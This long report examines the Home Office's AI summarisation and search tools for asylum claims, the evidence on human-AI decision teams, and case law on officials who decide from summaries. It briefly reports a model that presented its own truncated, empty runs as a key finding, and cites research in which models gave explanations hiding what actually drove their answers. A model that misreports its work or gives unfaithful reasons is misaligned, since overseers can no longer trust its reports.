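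Much of the remaining evidence is self-reported. Caseworkers logged their own times, and none of the 11 interviewed after the second phase felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. People are poor judges of whether advice has influenced them, as shown by the medical students who could not tell good chatbot advice from bad.

The pilot's most serious limitation is that a specialist removed the worst 9% of the tool's summaries before caseworkers saw them. The pilot therefore couldn't show how the errors in those summaries would affect decisions if caseworkers failed to notice them. The Home Office's evaluation recommended fixing the known limitations before a full rollout and running a larger evaluation afterwards.

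### Two hundred and three summaries

The search tool became available to all caseworkers from July 2025, and the summarisation tool followed on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, an MP had asked how accurate the tools were, and Norris answered with the pilot figures. Norris gave conflicting answers about the launch on 28 April, saying in one that the summarisation tool had become operational and in another that it had not.

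Specialists at the Home Office then checked 203 summaries produced between April and July. The results became public through freedom of information requests, and *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the fullest account of them. Of the 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 failed. Illingworth gives no result for the other 19, and the figures don't explain why. The failure rate is 24% if those 19 were never fully marked and are left out, or 32% if they all failed.

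Counting only the 45 summaries that failed the first review, the failure rate is 22%. The 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 28% if the specialists picked the summaries at random. Any summary that failed or raised a doubt went to a second review. Of these 56 already suspect summaries, 30 failed, which is 15% of the whole sample. If the 56 included all 45 first-round failures, the second review must have overturned at least 15 of them, so the specialists apparently found it hard to agree on what counts as a bad summary.

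These error rates are higher than the pilot's, as Open Rights Group says, but the two sets of figures measure different things. In the pilot, specialists removed a summary if it was inaccurate or missing information. In the later checks, according to the explanation Illingworth quotes, a summary failed if specialists considered it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scored it 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. The pilot also covered every summary from two units, whereas the later checks sampled a national rollout. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap. If the 334 logged cases were the 91% that survived the specialists' check, the confidence interval for the pilot's 9% is only about 6% to 12%. The tool may have got worse, but stricter marking or a harder mix of cases could produce the same rise.

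One of the marking form's five criteria is relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Specialists score each summary for relevance, but a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail.

Suppose an applicant tells her interviewer that the police arrested her twice, and that the second time an officer read her name from a list of party members. A summary that describes the first arrest correctly but omits the second contains no false statement. It would score well on consistency and badly on relevance, and it would pass unless the specialist decided that it wasn't useful for orientation. Some specialists probably would, so the form can catch omissions indirectly. But missing information alone is no longer a reason to remove a summary, as it was in the pilot, so the share of live summaries with a serious fault could be higher than 22%.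 The Home Office could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the relevance scores for the 203.

Critics also point out that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of the summaries. That percentage assumes a total of 70,000, an estimate based on the average number of cases the department handles in a month rather than a count of summaries. The small fraction is no reason to distrust the 22%, because a sample's precision depends mainly on how many items it contains. It matters more to the applicants whose summaries nobody checked, because if the tool wrote even 10,000 summaries in those months, about 2,200 would have failed, and the specialists found 45.

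Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email, and they sent seven reports in four months. Illingworth attributes the low number more to the reporting channel than to the quality of the summaries, since voluntary channels always under-report. The number may also be low because caseworkers missed faults. Unless they hardly used the tool, they must have seen hundreds of summaries that a specialist would have failed. Some may have noticed a fault and been too busy to report it, but the number is at least consistent with the experiments in which doctors missed many of the errors in front of them.

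Less is known about the search tool, for which the Home Office published no error rate. In its pilot, 79% of the 39 survey respondents were confident that its answers reflected the country notes and 5% were not. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026) reports that his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that testing had stopped by August.

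### Do the 23 minutes come out of reading?

Ministers say that the summarisation tool saves 23 minutes per case and that caseworkers still read everything. Illingworth argues that these claims conflict. The pilot measured the saving in time spent reviewing the transcript, so he argues that caseworkers save time only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript.

A caseworker who already knows from a summary that a claim depends on two arrests can read 50 pages faster than one who has to work that out while reading, because she knows which answers matter and needs to go back less. Caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher that showed them the basis of the claim. Many will need one, since the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%, according to Open Rights Group's analysis of Home Office data.

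The times are also consistent with this explanation. Forty-nine minutes for a 50-page transcript is about a minute a page, which is an ordinary reading speed if a page holds 250 words. The caseworkers who took 72 minutes may have read some parts twice, so the 23-minute difference isn't proof that anybody skipped a page.

They don't prove the opposite either, because a caseworker who reads the summary and skims the rest also saves time. Tuckett's inspection, which ended before the summarisation tool's rollout, describes an office where skimming would be tempting. Managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, when no core unit was meeting its quality targets. In a survey of caseworkers, 84% of respondents believed senior managers put quantity before quality. Annual attrition was 42%, and people typically left after about 11 months, so many of those now using the summaries have little experience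 to check them against.

Norris points out that the department's quality checks include whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted. A checker can see whether a decision mentions a medical letter, but would find it much harder to tell whether the caseworker read page 37 of the transcript. The check also covers the decision, not the summary. Open Rights Group overstates the problem when it says the summaries have no quality assurance, since the specialists' 203 checks are a limited form of it.

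Records of which pages a caseworker opened would help, but a page can be open on a screen while nobody reads it. Even a caseworker who reads every page may still give less weight to facts that the summary left out. A better test would measure how often final decisions address important facts that are in the transcript but missing from the summary. The Home Office could randomly assign cases to caseworkers with and without the summary, then compare the two groups. If both addressed the same share of those facts, ministers would be right that the tool only speeds up reading. If the group with summaries addressed fewer, the critics would be right about the danger, even if every caseworker had opened every page.

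An easier first step would be to use the specialists' relevance scores, which should identify summaries that left out something important, and check whether the missing facts appear in the decisions on those cases. Without a comparison group, this wouldn't prove that the tool caused any omissions from the decisions, but it would show whether caseworkers were finding what the summaries missed.

It is also unclear whether the tools have sped up the system. Open Rights Group found that the average number of initial decisions per month since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. The tools may not be the cause, because the queue for decisions had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025 and staff turnover was high. But the drop doesn't support the claim of greater efficiency, which still rests on times that caseworkers logged themselves in 2024.

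### Applicants don't see the summary

Asylum applicants can correct the record of their interview, but they don't see the summary the tool makes from it. The Home Office doesn't tell them it used AI on their claim, as Turley confirmed in a letter in August 2026. This removes one of the best available checks for errors, because an applicant such as the woman whose second arrest was left out would notice the omission at once.

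In March 2026 Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion it had commissioned from three barristers. The barristers concluded that applicants have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims and to see the summaries, and that keeping this from them is likely to be unlawful. They also argued that a caseworker who relies on a summary at the expense of the transcript risks ignoring relevant evidence or basing the decision on a mistake of fact. In their view, the Home Office has a duty to investigate how accurate the tools are, how they affect decisions, and whether something other than AI would do the job. They raised data protection too, because an applicant who can't see a summary can't correct false personal information in it.

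The opinion is an argument by lawyers for a campaigning client, based on public information, and no court has to follow it. Part of it is also out of date. The barristers had found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material, but Norris said the following month that caseworkers must read all of it. The barristers also wanted technical measures and audits to make sure they do, and Norris offered only the general quality checks in his answer.

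Open Rights Group called in October for the Home Office to suspend both tools and provide redress to the applicants affected. It also wants an independent audit with published results, an inspection by the borders inspector, and no further use of AI in asylum decisions without proper consultation and compliance with the law. The government had already said it had no plans for an independent audit because the tools were "still in early deployment and iteration". It had also said that the tools were missing from the public register of government algorithms because development began before registration became mandatory, and that officials were completing the entries retrospectively.

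The department has been slow to release the documents that outsiders need to judge the tools. It says it has completed equality assessments for both tools and that they show compliance with the law. When an MP asked about publication, a junior minister replied in *Asylum* (Tapp, 2026) that the department had not confirmed whether it would publish the data protection assessments. By October it had released only redacted versions. It has refused to disclose the prompts, which instruct the summarisation tool on what to keep and what to drop.

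A separate request was for information about how the Home Office had evaluated the pilots. The Information Commissioner upheld the department's refusal on 8 June 2026, when both tools were already in use. The grounds, given in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), were that the information concerned the formulation of policy and that the department had received some of it in confidence.

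By early December 2026 there was no sign that the Home Office had suspended either tool or agreed to an independent audit, and no court appeared to have ruled on the tools.

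## If software reviews evidence more accurately than people, why should it not decide?

The Home Office's assurances about its asylum tools depend on the caseworker, who is supposed to read everything and then decide. This protects applicants only if the caseworker's judgment improves on the software's. If a future tool assessed claims more accurately than the caseworker, the caseworker's corrections could add more errors than they removed. The argument for letting the more accurate method decide is much older than language models and has a lot of evidence behind it.

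### The case for delegation

Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared experts' predictions about people with those of formulas fitted to past cases. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as who would reoffend or succeed in training, and the formula did at least as well in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly beat the experts in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clearly lost in 6–16%. The experts did comparatively worse when they had interview material to work from, which counts against the view that asylum interviews especially need a human judge.

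Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built a formula to imitate the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians, and most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinician they imitated. Each formula contained only what its clinician already knew, but applied it the same way every time. Asylum decisions can vary widely between judges. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombian applicants at the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Unless those two judges had very different cases, at least one of them was deciding many cases wrongly.

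Delay also harms people. The hypothetical relapse drug would prevent 500 relapses a year among the funder's patients, so if the funder ends up paying for it after a two-year review, the delay will have caused about 1,000 relapses. Software that gave the same answer in a week would avoid nearly all of those.

People who review an AI's output can make it less accurate. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In one experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. People working with the AI were right 69% of the time, 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone.

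Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI generally did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended on which was stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination scored 0.46 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people alone when people were stronger, and 0.54 lower than AI alone when the AI was stronger.

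Most of those experiments used older, non-generative systems. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the original.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

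The −0.35 is less certain than the size of the update suggests, because only 171 of the 1,955 effects come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office. The comparison is also demanding, because it is with whichever scored higher, people or AI. When the two perform about equally well, the higher score in an experiment is partly luck, and an office that has to choose in advance can't know which will score higher. AI agents also did nearly all the work of the review, from the search to the statistics, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. An argument for trusting automated reviews that relies on this result therefore assumes that this automated review can be trusted.

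Even so, two separate bodies of research have now found that people overrule the AI when it is right and follow it when it is wrong, which fits the experiments on automation bias. Their knowledge still has value. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) points out that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments tends to beat either alone, presumably because their separate errors partly cancel out. The losses appear when a person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. In the 2026 update, teams also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis for future experiments.

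*Human learning* also raises the possibility that the poor results come partly from study designs in which people may never find out whether they were right and so can't learn when to trust the AI. Asylum caseworkers are in that position permanently, because they rarely learn what happened to someone they refused.

The case for letting software decide is strong where a fair test shows that it does better alone than with a human reviewer. Keeping the reviewer then means accepting more wrong decisions, and the people harmed by those decisions could reasonably ask what benefit justifies them.

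But Meehl's results don't automatically apply to language models. His formulas gave the same answer every time, whereas two runs of a language model on the same file can differ. Researchers could also count the formulas' errors, because the predicted events later happened or didn't, but for many institutional decisions nobody ever gets such a count.

### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. Somebody has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on the consequences of being wrong. For example, Rudner said we would demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

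Suppose several patients on the relapse drug develop liver failure, and the best possible reading of the evidence gives a probability p of 20% that the drug is the cause. A regulator has to withdraw the drug or leave it on sale. Withdrawing a harmless drug deprives patients of a useful treatment, a loss we can call C. Leaving a harmful drug on sale causes a loss H. The expected loss is (1 − p) × C from withdrawing the drug and p × H from leaving it on sale. Withdrawal is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C ÷ (C + H).

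Withdrawing a drug needlessly does little damage in a country where patients can switch to another that works nearly as well, but it does more damage in a country with no alternative.

| | C | H | Threshold | Decision at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative drug available | 1 | 9 | 10% | Withdraw |
| No alternative | 6 | 9 | 40% | Leave on sale |

Both regulators have read the evidence correctly, so software that returned either "withdraw" or "leave on sale" would be wrong for one of them. Even the summary "there is no convincing evidence of liver damage" depends on a threshold, because 20% is unconvincing in the second country and more than enough in the first.

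Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and let whoever has to act weigh the consequences. For software, this would mean the model provides the 20% and each regulator provides its own C and H. Most evidence reviews don't seem to divide that neatly, because people also make value choices in reaching the 20%.

In 2000, Heather Douglas described a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, an industrial pollutant, in which different groups of pathologists examined the same liver slides and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist has to decide whether a borderline slide shows a tumour, and she has good reason to say yes if she most fears missing a cause of cancer, or no if she most fears needless regulation. The total goes into the risk estimate as data in either case.

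The same formula applies to screening. If a review team thinks that missing an eligible study is as bad as opening 199 ineligible papers, it should keep any record with more than a 1 in 200 chance of being eligible. If it thinks that missing a study is only as bad as opening 19 ineligible papers, the threshold rises to 1 in 20. Software that returns only "include" or "exclude" has a threshold of this kind, even if nobody chose it.

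Defenders of delegation can answer that people should write the values into the instructions. Critics tend to underrate this answer, since a model with a stated threshold could well apply it more evenly than a committee whose members each have a private one. But people would still be making the value choice and delegating only its application, and they would have to be willing to write that choice down. An asylum office would have to state how many wrongly accepted claims are as bad as one wrongly refused refugee, and any number it published would start a political fight. At present each caseworker can apply her own number without stating it, which is not a point in favour of the present system.

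Better models weaken this objection only slightly. They may extract more information from the same evidence and so move some probabilities below 10% or above 40%, where the two regulators would agree. But if researchers have run only a few small trials, even a perfect reader of those trials will be uncertain, and someone will still have to judge which mistake is worse.

### Reasons for the person affected

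Someone who loses a home carer or an asylum claim has an interest in knowing why, whether or not the law requires an explanation. If she is told that she described only one arrest, she can point to the page of the transcript where she described the second, but if she is told only that her claim scored 0.31, she has nothing to answer. On this view, decision-makers should treat her as someone who can reply, and they fail to do so when they refuse her without reasons, even if the refusal is correct.

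A language model can write reasons for its answer, but those reasons may have little to do with what produced the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

People do much the same. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They said they had chosen on quality, and none mentioned the pair's position. An official who writes up a refusal may likewise be defending a conclusion she reached on the second page of the file.

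If reasons had to accurately record how somebody reached a decision, human decisions would often fail too. But reasons also commit the institution. An office that refuses one applicant because her dates were inconsistent has to explain itself if it accepts another with the same inconsistency, and an appeal judge can check whether the dates were inconsistent at all. Reasons can constrain the institution in these ways whoever drafted them, as long as the institution adopts them and somebody has the power to change the decision when the reasons turn out to be bad.

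This objection therefore supports requiring someone to take responsibility for the reasons more than it supports banning machine-written ones. The part about faithful explanations may weaken as researchers learn to trace how models reach their answers. The claim that somebody must answer to the applicant doesn't depend on the model's quality, but it matters less for approvals, since few people demand an explanation for those.

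### Judgment that nobody can mark

The accuracy figures for AI reviews come mostly from tasks with an answer key, such as deciding whether a paper is eligible or extracting the number of patients who took the drug. Weighing conflicting evidence has no answer key, so a model that extracts data accurately might still weigh it badly.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two research proposals on AI safety is better, a task closer to weighing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The benchmark contains 92 pairs with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, scored by researchers who felt strongly confident. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.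 Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error was about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5's result was hard to distinguish from guessing.

The comparison favours people, though, because Baig and colleagues kept the pairs on which researchers were confident and far apart. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers' agreement was only 53%. Fable 5 also reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each proposal answered it.

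A bigger problem is that the labels record researchers' opinions of the proposals, not the results of carrying them out. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) notes that judgments of research ideas often flip once people try the ideas. According to the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #195*, scores on TASTE decline with newer models once a shortcut is removed, and some fall below chance. A model that guesses at random should score about 50%, so unless the low scores are noise, those models' preferences differ consistently from the researchers'. Zvi suggests that the models and the researchers may hold different research philosophies. The benchmark can't show which philosophy is better.

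Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer who made the same mistake with the relapse trials might report patients who dropped out as patients the drug had failed.

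A score of 65% doesn't mean a model can do 65% of the job, because a person still has to find and fix the rest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Models are taking over some of the work, though. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates making such charts.

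This objection to delegation depends more than any other on how good the models are, so an institution that relied on it alone might have to abandon it as models improve. It will still be difficult to find out how good they are. A funder can eventually see whether relapses fell, but an asylum office mostly can't see whether its decisions were right, so it may have no way to show whether a model or its caseworkers weigh claims better.

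### The authority to decide

A correct answer from someone with no authority to decide doesn't bind anybody. A retired judge who reads asylum files at home might get more of them right than the tribunal, but she can't grant asylum, and neither can software, however accurate it is.

A decision process that people can understand and challenge matters most when they disagree about what the right answer is. The patients on the relapse drug committee disagreed about whether the weight gain was worth it, and no accuracy test could have settled that. They can still accept the committee's decision if they understand how its members reached it and have a way to challenge them. A model's 96% accuracy means little to somebody who rejects the standard its developers used to measure it.

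Some legislatures, however, have given software the power to decide. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. German administrative law allows fully automated decisions where legislation permits them and the authority has no discretion. The German limit is roughly the one implied by the argument from inductive risk, since an official with no discretion has no threshold to choose.

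Better models therefore don't weaken the argument from authority, but parliament can answer it with a single vote to let software decide. Accuracy would be a good reason to hold that vote. The best candidates are decisions that someone can check afterwards, that require little judgment under the rules, and whose errors are easy to reverse, such as whether a claimant has paid enough contributions to qualify for a benefit. Asylum is close to the worst candidate. The office rarely learns whether a claim was true, people disagree about how to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful grants, and nobody can reverse a wrongful deportation that ends in imprisonment.

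The argument about authority also applies to offices that have never officially delegated decisions to software. If caseworkers approve nearly everything a tool suggests, the tool is in effect making the decisions, although no legislature has agreed to that. Nobody with authority has then weighed the applicants' cases, and the few changes reviewers make may leave the decisions less accurate than the software's own.

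## What does the law require of an official who decides from a summary?

Officials in Britain and the United States usually have to consider the evidence that matters before they decide, but they have never had to read every page themselves.

### Ten thousand pages about livestock

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order capping what agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling livestock. The agents sued, alleging that he had neither read nor heard any of the evidence or their arguments, and knew only what his staff had told him. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court ruled that the agents could have the order set aside if they proved this, because the statute required a "full hearing". The Court said that "the one who decides must hear", and it counted reading the evidence as hearing it. Subordinates could gather, sift and analyse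 the evidence, but the official who made the decision still had to consider and appraise it.

The Secretary could perhaps have delegated both the hearing and the decision. An Assistant Secretary had heard the oral argument, and if he had also made the order, the only question would have been whether he had the power to. The justices objected to one official hearing the case while another, who hadn't heard it, made the decision. Much the same happens when a language model goes through a file and a caseworker signs the refusal without considering the evidence, except that nobody could have authorised the model to hold a hearing.

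The case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1938 as *Morgan v. United States*, this time with the Secretary's own testimony. The record contained about 10,000 pages of transcript and more than 1,000 pages of statistics. He had looked at parts of it occasionally, taken the agents' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument home to read, and discussed with his staff the 180 findings they had drafted. He called the order his "own independent reactions" to those findings.

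The justices assumed that the Secretary had understood the evidence well enough. They still struck down his order, because the staff who drafted the findings had also presented the government's case, and the livestock agents saw the findings only when the order was final. The Secretary's reliance on summaries was therefore less of a problem than the agents' inability to answer them. The barristers' opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools makes a similar argument about applicants who never see the summary of their interview. The parallel is inexact because the livestock findings were one side's proposed conclusions, whereas an interview summary should contain only what the applicant said.

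The Secretary then held a new hearing and fixed the rates again. At the trial that followed, the agents questioned him at length about how much of the record he had studied and how he had consulted his staff. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his new order and said that he should never have faced those questions, any more than a judge should. A 1971 ruling allows such questioning mainly where there is strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour.

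American officials therefore have a duty that outsiders can rarely check. The 1941 rule is sensible because every losing party would otherwise want to cross-examine the official. But case-handling software can now record which pages an official opened and for how long. Such a log isn't testimony about what the official was thinking, though a government lawyer would probably argue that it serves the same purpose. The 1936 ruling also concerned a process resembling a trial, which the justices distinguished from ordinary executive action, so it doesn't establish how a health department must read the evidence for a funding programme.

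### When the summary leaves something out

In 1986, Australia's High Court considered an omission from a summary given to a minister, in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend*. The minister had to decide whether to support a grant of land to its traditional Aboriginal owners, and the law required him to consider the harm to other people's interests. A mining company had told earlier ministers that the official report on the claim was wrong about the location of a uranium deposit, and so understated what the company stood to lose. The summary that officials gave the new minister left this out.

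The court accepted that a minister may rely on a summary. But if the summary omits a fact that the law requires him to consider, he has failed to consider it, and his decision is unlawful unless the fact was insignificant. England's Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2005, in a challenge to a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava. It held that a minister doesn't automatically know what his officials know, so his briefing has to include whatever the law requires him to take into account. It upheld the ban because the omission wasn't serious enough to make it unlawful.

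This reasoning applies whether a person or a machine wrote the summary. Suppose an AI summary leaves out an asylum applicant's second arrest, and the caseworker doesn't find it in the transcript and refuses the claim without considering it. The applicant has to show that the arrest mattered, that it was in the file, and that the caseworker didn't consider it. She doesn't have to prove automation bias or show that anyone was careless.

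She can at least suspect this, because she remembers describing the arrest and can see that the refusal letter doesn't mention it. She would find it much harder to spot an omission from the information about her country, since she may never have seen the source. The rule also covers only facts that the official was legally bound to consider. A court might well not object if a summary of Mrs Hale's care note left out her daughter's Sunday visits, but it would take the omission of both falls more seriously.

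### Whose decision is it?

When a British statute gives a power to a minister, civil servants usually exercise it. The Court of Appeal accepted this practice in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), after a food manufacturer complained that an official rather than the minister had decided to requisition its factory. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers could not personally attend to everything done in their name, and that they answered to Parliament for what their officials did.

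David Illingworth, in an essay on the Bar Council's website, explains that an official who decides for a minister acts as the minister's "alter ego", so the decision is constitutionally the minister's own. Because this is not delegation, the usual legal limits on delegation, such as how closely the person with the power must supervise, don't apply. He also raises the problem of decisions that algorithms make, or help to make, in the minister's name.

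Carltona assumes a civil servant who can exercise the minister's discretion, so it would be strange to extend it to software, although one could argue for doing so because the minister would still answer to Parliament for a bad tool, as for an incompetent official. No extension is needed as long as a caseworker makes the decision, because Carltona covers her and the software is an aid, like a database or a calculator. The difficulty comes when she has the power and signs the letter but the answer came from the software.

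Two older rules apply to an official who decides from a summary. She must not fetter her discretion, meaning that she can follow a policy but must stay willing to listen to someone with a reason to depart from it. She also must not hand the decision to somebody the law hasn't authorised to make it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a minister broke both rules. He refused to let a company dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. Although he had the power to decide and signed the refusal himself, the High Court quashed it because he had in effect let a colleague decide.

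Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, argue that automation bias can lead officials into the same two errors, fettering their discretion to an algorithm built in-house or improperly delegating it to the outside company that developed one. They write that unthinking reliance on such tools "probably" breaches the rules, and the caution is justified. The minister in the gravel case had stated his policy openly, so it was easy to prove. A habit of trusting software is harder to prove, because officials don't announce it and a caseworker who has it may sincerely believe that she weighed everything herself.

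A high acceptance rate alone wouldn't show that caseworkers defer to a tool. If they accept 99% of its suggestions, the tool may be right 99% of the time. A claimant would need to know what caseworkers do when the tool is wrong. An office can find this out by planting errors in the suggestions, but a claimant can't.

The guide by Zerilli and colleagues also recommends barring people from interfering with software's output where the software performs much better than they do at some part of a task. This is hard to reconcile with the guide's own legal argument. The bar makes sense for arithmetic, but if the output settles a question that a statute leaves to an official's discretion, barring her from changing it would fetter that discretion by design. Evidence that human corrections can lower accuracy doesn't give her employer a legal justification. Until legislators change the law, she has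 to remain free to disagree with the software, even if she would be wrong more often than right.

### When the output itself counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply where a contract requires such a decision, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Having a person approve the result may not be enough for an organisation to avoid these rules.

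In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about someone who was then refused a loan. The agency argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

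One reason was that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant couldn't then require SCHUFA to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

It's unclear whether a summary could meet the same test. A bank can decide to refuse anyone whose score is below a certain number. An ordinary summary gives no such number, but it can still have a large influence, which an office could measure. Suppose a council had two true summaries written of each of 100 files like Mrs Hale's, one stressing independence and the other stressing risk. If care managers refused 70 people after reading the first set and 40 after reading the second, the choice of summary would have changed the result for at least 30 people in 100. That is a large influence on who gets care,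 but well short of "almost all cases". The court didn't set a minimum, so nobody knows whether 30 in 100 would be enough.

The gap in protection is also smaller when the same department produces the summary and makes the decision, because the person can ask that department about both. A plain summary is therefore probably not a decision under the SCHUFA test. A summary that ended with "low credibility", or sorted claims into strong and weak, would be much closer to a credit score, particularly if officials nearly always followed the label.

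An Australian appeal court took almost the opposite approach in 2018, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*. A tax officer had entered some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter telling a taxpayer that the office would drop certain interest charges if he paid a lump sum by a set date. He paid, but the office then said that nobody had decided to drop the charges. Two of the three judges agreed, holding that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and that nobody had done so. The third judge dissented, pointing out that automated systems were changing how governments make decisions.

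On the majority's view, a refusal that software issued without anyone thinking about it might not be a decision. That could help an applicant who wants a person to consider the claim, but it would also let a department disown an approval, as it did in that case.

### What makes human involvement meaningful?

The UK has its own version of Article 22, and its courts can take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK rules, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision by profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can add detail by regulation.

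The Act made solely automated decisions easier to use in most areas, provided that people can find out about them, respond, contest them and get a human to intervene. It kept tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion, ethnicity or political opinions. Asylum claims and care assessments nearly always involve such data, so whether a decision was lawful could depend on whether the caseworker's involvement was meaningful.

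In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered token human involvement under the EU rules in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court concluded that their role had been little more than symbolic.

When an official works from a summary, the important question is probably what else she has in front of her. An official who has the file as well as a recommendation can disagree with the recommendation. If she has only the summary, she can still disagree with a conclusion drawn from it, but she can't tell if the summary itself is wrong.

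The EU's AI Act goes further and mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and stay aware of their possible tendency to rely on it too much. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since the doctors who had taken 20 hours of AI training still followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output.

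These duties were due to apply to systems for asylum, public benefits and the courts from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Even then, they may not cover every summarising tool. The Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision, including those that perform only a "preparatory task". A developer will naturally say that summarising is preparatory, but that depends on how much the summary influences the official, which the developer can't know without testing the tool on officials.

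### Seven citations in a funding notice

A ruling in Washington in August 2026 concerned errors in an agency's published reasons. Such errors are much easier to challenge than those in a summary that an official read in private. Since 2010, Congress has funded programmes to reduce teenage pregnancy, and about three quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes that "rigorous evaluation" has proved effective. On 23 June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new funding notices that required applicants to promote abstinence and "body literacy", which it defined as the ability to understand how the body functions in a state of health. Three days later HHS cancelled most of the existing grants. Two counties and two non-profits sued.

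The notices cited seven articles on body literacy. According to a declaration filed with the plaintiffs' motion, five could not be found as cited. Two of those five appeared to be entirely made up. The other three were not in the journals named, but their titles resembled those of articles in other journals.

Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted that count in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). He wrote that the notices cited studies that seemed either not to exist or not to support the claims made for them, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". That is an inference from the pattern of errors, and the opinion doesn't identify who wrote the notices or what software they used.

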